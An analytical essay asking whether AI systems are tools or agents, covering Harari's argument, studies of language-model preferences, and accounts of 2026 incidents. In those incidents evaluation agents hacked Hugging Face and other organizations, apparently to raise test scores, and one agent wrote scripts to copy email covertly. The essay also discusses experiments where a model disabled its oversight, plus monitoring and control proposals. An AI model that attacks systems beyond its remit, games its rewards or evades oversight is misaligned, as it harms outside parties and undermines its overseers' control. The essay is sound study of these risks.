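The chess program needs less supervision than the chatbot but is less worrying, because it can affect only the game. The chatbot's efficacy is low for a different reason. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on what they write, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. Much of the difference between the chatbot and the coding agent comes from the tools the agent can use. A current agent that works overnight on a company's servers without asking for approval would probably score 4 for autonomy.

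The grades depend heavily on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo 1 for efficacy, but under their matrix it would have scored 3 if they had counted its dominance on the Go board as comprehensive control of a simulated environment. The profiles are still more useful than a single label, because an operator can use them to see what to change. For example, an operator can lower a coding agent's efficacy by removing its access to payments, without first settling what an agent is.

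### Consciousness, responsibility and stable goals

None of these scales measures consciousness. Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude it, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require humanlike mental states. They say a robot can cross a room and do complicated work there without humanlike beliefs about the room. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used systems, "autonomy" means only that software runs without a person in the loop, not that it has a will. In principle, an AI system wouldn't need to feel anything to empty a bank account, and being conscious wouldn't by itself give it influence over anything.

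Moral responsibility requires more than agency. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must be able to make a commitment, recognize it as its own and answer for it. He thinks language models can't do this because they draw each word at random, according to probabilities the model assigns, and he doesn't count a random draw as authorship. He also argues that their words have meaning only for the people who read them, much as "22°C" on a thermometer is about the temperature only because people read it that way. A model may argue for keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, without treating either position as binding.

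His claim about meaning is controversial, since a functionalist would say a state gets its meaning from the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. His point about randomness is sound, but it doesn't count against agency in the causal sense. When sampling is switched off and the model always picks the most likely word, a coding agent can still detect that a command has failed and try another.

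If Keshet is right, nobody can properly blame a language model. He concludes that responsibility stays with its designers, deployers, users and institutions. Chan and colleagues agree about responsibility but reject the idea that AI agency is a myth. They warn that people who think AI agency is impossible won't notice when they are giving up their own agency to machines. The law can treat something as an agent without settling these questions. Fourie points out that a corporation can own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit in its own name, while a child has legal rights but generally can't make contracts.

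An agent doesn't need stable goals either. A coding agent may repair a payroll program in the morning and delete another in the afternoon, because its goal comes largely from the request. It passes the causal test both times. Kenton and colleagues mention a stricter account by the researcher Richard Ngo, which requires much more, including self-awareness, coherence and large-scale goals. Those properties matter for only some fears. A system with no lasting goal is unlikely to spend years working towards power, but it could still wreck a company's records within minutes.

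### Harari's argument

Harari has put his argument in several ways. In the Noema interview he said that people decide what a printing press prints and which cities an atom bomb destroys, whereas an AI starts to make such decisions itself. In his speech at Davos in 2026, which TubeScript transcribed, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, adds invention: Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. The conclusion about power comes from a television interview that Margaryan quotes. Put together, the argument runs:

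1. A tool does not decide anything; the person using it does.
2. AI makes decisions and invents new ideas by itself.
3. So AI is not a tool but an agent.
4. So AI could take power away from people.

Harari's argument uses "decide" in two senses. When he says it is your decision what to do with a knife, he means that you choose the purpose, salad or murder. When he says that AIs in banks decide who gets a loan, he means that a program, and nobody else, produces the answer. The bank has already chosen the purpose, which is to lend money profitably. For the argument to work, both premises have to use the word in the same sense, which in the table below means a "no" followed by a "yes".

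| What "decide" means | Do ordinary tools do it? | Does AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Settle an outcome that no person chose | Yes, for example landmines | Yes |
| Select an action for its effects | No, with a few borderline cases | Some systems, such as coding agents |
| Choose a purpose of one's own and stand by it | No | Disputed |

Harari's argument is sound only in the middle row, and even there it supports less than he claims. Some AI systems are agents, and they differ in an important way from hammers, printing presses and bombs. But they can still be tools in some sense, since people make them for a purpose and remain responsible for them, as with a sheepdog. The argument also doesn't apply to all AI, since a program that scores loan applications by a fixed formula is closer to the thermostat.

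Harari's other supporting claims are mixed. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that he also based the distinction on AI's ability to learn independently. That is only partly true of today's language models, which can use what they find during a task but usually keep the same weights until their developers train them again. His claim about invention is stronger, because AI systems do produce ideas their makers never had, contrary to the usual reading of Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine. But an invention can just as well add to the power of whoever owns the machine.

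Harari's best example is social media. He says companies set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on a site, and the algorithms came to promote hatred and fear because these worked well, though nobody had asked for either. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, a system that recommends whatever content a model of the user predicts will get clicks. If that model is trained on data from past users, a change in how content shifts people's opinions would change what the system recommends. By the causal test, such a system could be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it was designed to aim only at predicted clicks. The damage that Harari attributes to these algorithms is less certain. When researchers replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, they found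 no significant change in political polarization.

AI systems need more than agency to gain power over people. They must have access to something important and be capable enough to use it. Their actions must leave people with less say than before, and people must be unable or unwilling to take back control.

Harari argues that AI can gain power through access to human institutions. He compares it to a lawyer, who is helpless in the savannah but, within the legal system, more powerful than any lion. AI doesn't have to build an army, he says, if people install it in banks, media companies and government offices. In a 2023 essay quoted by Econlib, he suggests that AI could also form intimate relationships with people and use those relationships to change their opinions. He thinks a company can shut down one faulty system, but that nobody could switch off billions of them across every hospital,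 school and army, any more than people could have stopped the Industrial Revolution.

Harari says much less about why AI systems would use their position against people. He warns dictators that AI is like the powerful subordinates who overthrew Roman emperors, but those subordinates wanted the throne. An AI that runs a bank's lending for the bank's benefit leaves the bank in charge. Some researchers argue that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power, and Harari's conclusion depends on that argument or one like it. Otherwise, people may lose power to other people rather than to AI. The economist Pierre Lemieux made this objection in his Econlib article. He argued that the state control of AI Harari wants could end with governments using it against disobedient citizens.

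Harari's best reply is that a machine is dangerous, even without purposes of its own, if it makes choices nobody can predict and those choices take effect. He comes close to saying this in the Noema interview, where he claims that a system isn't AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. That definition is too strict, but he is right about the danger. Losing medical records harms a patient just as much when the software that deleted them had no intentions.

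The reply shows that AI can do serious harm, but Harari wants to establish more than that. Unpredictable errors can ruin a company, as they nearly did at Knight Capital, but they don't give an AI control over people. To have control, an AI would have to make choices that consistently push in one direction, as a strong chess program does. Its human opponent can be very confident that it will win, even without being able to predict its next move.

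## Whether today's AI systems behave as tools or as agents

A chess program pushes towards a win because its programmers gave it that one aim. Nobody gives a language model a single aim, since developers train it for many tasks and users add their own requests. A model that also pushed steadily in a direction nobody had requested would be much closer to the AI that Harari fears. Researchers have looked for such a direction by asking models what they prefer. The incidents of 2026 provide a different kind of evidence, about what agents do when left to finish a task.

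### What models choose when someone asks

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model to answer A or B to indicate which it would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick A, or always B, when they have no preference. "Prefer" here means only that a model picks one outcome more often than another.

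They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce each model's choices. Every outcome gets a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for *x* is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time. No set of numbers will fit a model that answers haphazardly, so a good fit is evidence of an underlying order.

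Larger models fitted better and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

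OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to having their values changed, but most were also more averse to gaining power by coercion.

The ten-to-one figure comes from fitting curves of the form U(N) = *a* ln N + *b* to the answers, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*). When a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, *a* is small, so even a slight tilt towards one country produces a huge exchange rate.

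In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries because it had no way to decline. They asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. Its answers again produced a ranking on a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one side, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral middle.

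They also put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, changing only the layout by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys. In a separate test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

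The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. Its developers train it to give inoffensive answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny its ranking if asked outright. The rankings barely moved when they changed the language, punctuation and labels. But because the list includes items as different as a kayak and an asteroid, its overall order would stay roughly the same even if many neighbouring items changed places. The strong preferences are probably robust, and the finer ones, including those between nationalities, much less so.

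### Later tests of consistency

A consistent preference should hold when the preferred option improves. For example, a model that chooses protecting a forest over opening a museum should still choose the forest if the protection becomes stronger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by taking statements from the original list and writing seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

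Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1 per cent. Larger models weren't reliably better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 per cent of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 per cent. Reasoning improved all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse. The models almost always picked the better of two versions when they saw them side by side, so they weren't failing because they misunderstood the statements.

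The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, and the models did usually choose better versions more often. They were much more consistent on some subjects than others. With reasoning on, the average was 89 per cent for life and species but 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues left out the outcomes about power-seeking and self-preservation, which the original list already varied by degree, so their results are weak evidence about the preferences that would matter most in a takeover.

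Wording can matter even more. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models voted in a scenario where their own interest conflicted with the group's. They chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time under one description and 68.8 per cent under another that was logically equivalent. The 30 models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) were steadier. Most gave nearly the same answers about short-term and long-term rewards when the options had different labels, though some models' answers shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the surrounding story changed.

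### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

A ranking of outcomes is dangerous only if a model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier experiment with seven newer models and found the same order in their choices. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of those the researchers had held back.

They then set the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, the sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high in one version of each task, and something it had ranked low in the other. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from. Entries from the high-ranked version won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the incentive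 made no detectable difference.

The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the resulting entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. A person who cared about saving lives would presumably try harder to save more of them without being urged.

However, the entries got worse when a win would benefit a harmful cause, and they won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. The researchers had picked causes that developers probably train models to oppose. So the purpose of a task can affect how well a model does it, at least where training has targeted that purpose. Zhou and Ackerman report that earlier work by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences affected their donation advice and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work.

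Models don't always play games the way their answers to direct questions suggest. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed more concerned for others and the environment when asked directly than when playing three social dilemmas, where they favoured their own payoff more strongly than expected.

Mazeika and colleagues were right that models' choices have a structure, but there is little evidence that models have stable aims across situations. They are more consistent within a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a target on a grid. The agent coped with intermediate goals and with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal could mislead it. One would expect this of an agent that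 gets its goal from the request.

### Unsanctioned actions in 2026

Much of the evidence about the damage such agents can do comes from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks agents to attack a practice target to find out how good they are at hacking. Three sets of findings from 2026 are the most important:

- In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.
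- Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, and Hindustan Times counts four incidents that the company disclosed between July and September.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

The evidence for the first incident is unusually good. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Anthropic is the main source for its own incidents.

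Only the British test gives a rate, which is 10 runs in 122, or 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. It can't be carried over to other settings, such as an office where an agent sorts invoices. Hindustan Times reports 19 actions in all, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Lost control or a badly arranged test

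Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook with that broad definition of an agent, said at a conference in India in November 2026 that the world was "already seeing significant loss of control events". He meant, roughly, that people could no longer reliably direct or stop the systems. He warned that the next events could happen in financial markets.

The companies emphasize the test conditions. In its technical report, OpenAI called the attack unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but the evaluations were connected to the real internet by mistake.

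Russell and the companies agree on more than this suggests. Russell also says the agents attacked Hugging Face because someone had asked them to do well in an exam, and he doesn't claim they wanted power. OpenAI admits to more than a faulty set-up, describing the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's findings, reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. The practical disagreement is about what will happen next.

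| | If faulty test conditions were the main cause | If people are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Where incidents happen | Almost entirely in tests with faulty set-ups or reduced safeguards | In ordinary use as well |
| What the actions serve | The assigned test | The assigned task, or something nobody assigned |
| How people respond | They stop the agents once they see a warning | They miss the warning or misjudge it |
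| What happens after repairs | Incidents become rare | New kinds of incident keep appearing |

The best-documented incidents happened in tests, which supports the companies' position. But Hindustan Times also mentions ROME, an Alibaba agent whose researchers reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorization. That seems unlikely to have helped it pass a hacking test.

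Most of the known actions served the assigned test. OpenAI said its models were trying to cheat by looking for answers online, which it calls "reward hacking" (Small, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and another Anthropic model compromised unrelated accounts before backing off. These actions look more like mistakes about the limits of a test than attempts to escape it.

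An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to explain in this way. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure. If that is right, safety training produced behaviour nobody had asked for.

Russell's best evidence is how people responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. CyberScoop reports that the underlying behaviour had first appeared more than two months before the breach. The staff could have stopped the evaluation in June, but they didn't understand what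 they were looking at, a problem Wiener had warned of in 1960.

Even so, Russell overstates how much control OpenAI lost, or at least goes beyond what the company has acknowledged. He says the agents took over "a large part of OpenAI", whereas OpenAI says they compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. People regained control, and the company investigated and changed its procedures.

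It is too early to know whether the repairs will work. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise could mean that agents are getting harder to control, that companies are running more of them, or that people were more willing to report incidents after the news from Hugging Face. A count of incidents per thousand hours of agent use would be much more informative.

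The misconfiguration reading explains how the agents could reach other companies' computers, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked them. A calculator with an internet connection would not have broken into anything, whereas OpenAI's agents did because it was one way to raise a score. They would presumably have behaved differently if breaking in had offered no advantage, and this makes them agents in the causal sense, even though people had set the task.

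A company can't turn an AI agent into a tool by calling it one. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains about rivals who repeat that "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. He has an obvious interest in criticizing them, but he is right that the label doesn't change the product.

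### The danger of reading intentions into anecdotes

Stories about AI agents make it easy to imagine a mind behind the actions. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned against this in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Their paper is about "scheming", the idea that AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't want.

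*Lessons from a Chimp: AI "Scheming" and the Quest for Ape Language* compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes human language. In the 1960s and 1970s, a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children collected these stories and took them as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all the exchanges between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

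Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable its oversight. The model sometimes did so, and the researchers called this scheming, although the model could simply have been following a forceful instruction. Models' written reasoning is also a poor guide to their motives. In another study, hints often changed a model's answer, but the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

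Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, clear theories and less language borrowed from human psychology. They want better methods because they think the risk might be serious.

The incidents of 2026 answer part of this criticism. Nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face to see whether agents would do it, and the institute reported how many runs went wrong out of a known total in its later test. But the agents' motives are still uncertain, and investigators can't take the agents' reasoning at face value. Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment that repeats such a test inside a sealed copy of a network, with a scorer that gives no credit for stolen answers. If the attacks stopped, that would be good evidence that the agents had attacked to improve their scores. If the attacks continued, researchers would have to look for another cause, such as habits left over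 from training.

People who worry about AI sometimes reply that the harm to Hugging Face was the same whatever the agents intended. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the incidents because machines have no intentions.

The question about goals still matters, because the answer affects which precautions will work. If an agent reached a real company only because someone gave it the wrong address, correcting the address solves the problem. If it attacked the company to raise its own score, it may look for another way to raise it after its developers block the first. They would then have to change what they reward as well as what the agent can reach.

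## Whether powerful AI could be kept as a tool

Developers wouldn't have to worry about what an agent might attack if they never let AI act. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known proposal of this kind while helping to run GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the danger of superintelligence. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, partly because he thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

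The institute expected a superintelligence to act on the world in order to maximize some goal, so it hoped to find one that would be safe. Karnofsky put the chance that this would end in disaster above 90 per cent, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the goal, because nobody could test it first.

### An AI that only shows its plan

His alternative worked like Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking anyone would serve no purpose, because the program only shows the route.

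In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives that also score well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky saw no reason they couldn't do the same with a very powerful AI. If the tool needed more data, it could list what was missing and let people decide whether to collect it. It might also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

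Yudkowsky replied the same year that this is much easier to describe in English than to program. The AI would have to understand what its user wanted, predict the effects of a plan, search an enormous number of plans and explain its choice, and Karnofsky hadn't said how it would do any of these. Yudkowsky was particularly worried about the explanation. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer drug, people may have no way to check the claim.

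Designers could try to reward the AI for being understood, but that gives it a reason to influence its user. Yudkowsky gives an example that came from one of his readers. A sick man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it tells him that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the forecast accurate.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car, for example, corrects a skid without the driver's permission. He was right about that, but he didn't show that an adviser is as dangerous as an agent. He left open whether a planning program might be the best design, and mainly argued that building one safely would take the same expertise.

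Language models have partly vindicated Karnofsky. If an operator takes away a coding agent's ability to run commands, the same model can still suggest which commands to run. But the agent normally plans as it acts. It runs a test, reads the error and decides what to try next, so without the ability to act it also loses much of the information it would have planned with. Karnofsky's two steps, calculating a plan and carrying it out, are harder to separate than they looked in 2012.

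### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes his categories. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a *sovereign* acts on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-range. Bostrom used "tool" for a system that its designers haven't built to pursue goals. An oracle may be a tool in this sense, or it may be an agent that can act only by answering. Today's coding agents are closest to genies.

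Bostrom thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its user's. The clearest case is a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle gives two large primes as the factors of a number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. However, an oracle that works perfectly can still give its owner great power, and its design does not stop the owner from misusing it.

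He was less confident about tools than Karnofsky was. A program that solves very hard problems has to search a vast range of solutions, and the highest-scoring one may be something its users would never have considered or accepted. He even suggested in *Superintelligence* that building a superintelligence openly as an agent could make it more predictable. If its designers kept its values separate from its beliefs, people could inspect the values and predict roughly what it would try to bring about. That was a reasonable hope in 2014, but developers don't know how to find a separate set of values in a neural network's weights.

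### An adviser nobody can check

Suppose a company that runs a country's electricity grid asks an AI every evening to plan which power stations will run the next day and which lines will close for repairs. In the first year, engineers check each plan and change parts of it. By the third year, a plan contains 40,000 settings and the engineers usually make it worse when they change something, so they accept every plan without reading it.

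The AI is still a tool in the sense that people built it for a purpose and answer for the results. But people no longer make the decisions that matter, even though an engineer approves each plan, because the engineer would approve any plan. If one plan in a thousand would cause a disaster, the expected number of disasters per year is

365 × 0.001 × (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the chance that the engineers catch a bad plan. When they catch nine out of ten, they can expect a disaster about every 27 years. When they have stopped reading and *c* is zero, they can expect one in less than three years, as they could from an agent that carried out the same plans itself. The only remaining advantage of the adviser is the night between the plan and its execution, when somebody might still stop it.

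Whether the adviser is an agent depends on how it chooses its plans. One version scores each plan by what would happen if the engineers carried it out exactly. If the engineers did the opposite of what it recommended, it would keep recommending the same plans, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. Another version predicts what the engineers will do after reading each possible report, and shows them the report with the best expected result. It might exaggerate a risk to stop them from closing a line. This version is an agent by the causal test, even though it only writes reports. A company could build it by accident if it retrained the adviser on the results that followed its advice.

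Stuart Armstrong, who has written a great deal about oracles, also worried about the summary. In *Tools versus agents* he imagined asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If nobody had managed to specify which consequences a summary must mention, an adviser could rank killing everyone first and describe it in pleasant terms without intending to deceive.

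He later proposed a way to stop an oracle from steering its readers. A device occasionally hides the answer before anyone sees it, and the developers score the oracle only when this happens, so it can't raise its score by influencing what people do. This works for predicting something like tomorrow's demand for electricity, which people can measure whether or not anyone read the forecast. It wouldn't work for choosing a plan, because nobody finds out how good a hidden plan was.

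As a simpler check, the engineers can run a plan through a separate simulator to see whether it overloads a line, even if they don't understand why the plan is good. The simulator would catch many bad plans, but only those that fail in ways its programmers thought to include. It might pass a plan that slowly made the country dependent on one gas pipeline.

The engineers may not keep the AI as only an adviser. *Tools want to become agents*, also by Armstrong, points out that the AI is one of the resources its owner can use, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself. This would often be good advice on a grid, where a fault can spread in seconds.

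### The argument that agents will win

Even if somebody built a safe adviser, other people might prefer agents. Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave the fullest version of this argument. It has five steps:

1. An AI that acts for itself gets more done than one that waits for a person.
2. An AI that can act also learns better, so it becomes more capable even at answering questions.
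3. Companies and armies compete, and those with the more useful AI tend to win.
4. Laws and fear of accidents may slow the change, but the pressure will always be there.
5. So agents will displace tools unless they are considerably worse at something important.

The first step depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's part of a job takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human supervisor can at most double its speed.

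The rule also implies that human supervision takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to review it. Dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If a later model does the job in six minutes, dropping the review saves more than nine-tenths of the time, which makes the job eleven times faster. Branwen adds that the supervisor may eventually do more harm than good. When people first teamed up with chess computers, strong players chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

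The second step can be illustrated by a search for the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Someone with only a record of tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them to find the answer to within a degree or so. Someone who can choose the tests needs about ten. They start at 500 degrees, then go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which divides it by 1,024 after ten tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo improved in a similar way. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, but it became better than any human by playing against itself.

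Branwen's second step is right about training but doesn't fully support his conclusion. AlphaGo learned by acting, but it could act only on a Go board. A developer could let a model experiment inside a sealed simulation and then sell it only as an adviser. OpenAI's gains from post-training support the idea that trial and error makes models more capable, but they don't show that models have to practise on the real internet.

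Competition doesn't always remove people from decisions either. The Soviets had a strong military reason to let Perimeter launch missiles by itself, but they still kept officers in the bunker. Speed matters less when one mistake could be fatal. Karnofsky also answered the argument from competition. If people will race to launch dangerous agents, he wrote, the sensible response is security measures that stop them, since anyone reckless enough to do it would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too. This would still require someone to enforce the restriction. Steve, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, also sees this as a coordination problem and still thinks such research is worth doing. That seems right, because nobody can agree to use a safe design that doesn't exist.

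### What companies have sold since 2025

The market has mostly gone as Branwen expected. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, noted that big AI companies were informally calling 2025 the "year of the agent". That January, OpenAI released Operator, which clicks through websites for the user, and a month later Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic said Claude Code was earning at a rate of a billion dollars a year by November, six months after its general release. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, says this is happening because agents make business sense and users want them.

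Claude Code, a coding agent, asks for permission before it runs most commands, but users can turn this off. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users turned it off in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. This looks like the grid company in its second year. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. They had changed from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if they can recognize them.

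Sales of agents show that customers will pay for an AI that acts, so a voluntary ban on agents would be expensive for whoever adopted it. But these sales don't prove that tools are dying out. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and many of them only wanted an answer. Programming also suits agents unusually well, because a test can show whether the code works and the user can usually undo a mistake.

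### Designs that limit the AI in other ways

Later proposals were designed to keep more of the usefulness of agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many separate services, each with a bounded task, could give people everything they wanted from a superintelligence. In drug development, one service might search the literature, another predict how a molecule will bind, and a third design the laboratory test. Each would receive fixed resources, return its result and stop. A service could be far better than any human at its task without having any aim that lasted after the task was done.

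According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler thought human researchers would still have to apply what AI services found. In his view, someone could in theory automate all of AI research, but it would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. He expected somebody to eventually build a dangerous general agent anyway, and hoped people would by then have superintelligent services to help contain it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as later writing that the importance of worries about agents was "assumed, not debated".

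DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good example of what Drexler had in mind. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and biologists decide how to use the predictions. But his forecast about the industry has been less accurate, since the same general models now translate, program, plan and do some of OpenAI's research. Bounded services can also combine into an agent. If one program's output automatically starts the next, the chain may find a way around someone's attempt to block it, even though no single program in it would.

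In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate what is true and have no goals in the world. One part would propose theories that could explain the data and give each a probability. A second part would answer questions by averaging over the theories. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate people and their aims.

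The Scientist AI could also guard an agent. Before the agent acts, it would calculate

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

and block the action if the result is above a limit. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file. The guard gives an 80 per cent probability to the theory that another copy exists, in which case the chance of harm is 1 per cent, and 20 per cent to the theory that this is the only copy, in which case it is 95 per cent. The total is 0.008 + 0.19, or about 20 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the guard blocks the deletion, although it thinks the file is probably a duplicate. An agent that simply acted on its best guess would have deleted it.

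Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about 30 million dollars to develop the design. It was then still a research plan, and the hardest part was getting honest probabilities out of a very large network. Researchers have tested simpler safeguards. In 2023, Redwood Research used a weaker, trusted model to score a stronger model's code for signs of sabotage, so that people could concentrate on the most suspicious cases. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a chatbot's input and output for help with dangerous weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the chatbot's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, although a few people got past them in a public contest soon afterwards.

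These results are encouraging, but recognizing a forbidden recipe is much easier than predicting everything an action might cause. A guard also needs the power to stop the agent, because people may not act on a warning, as people at OpenAI did not before the attack on Hugging Face.

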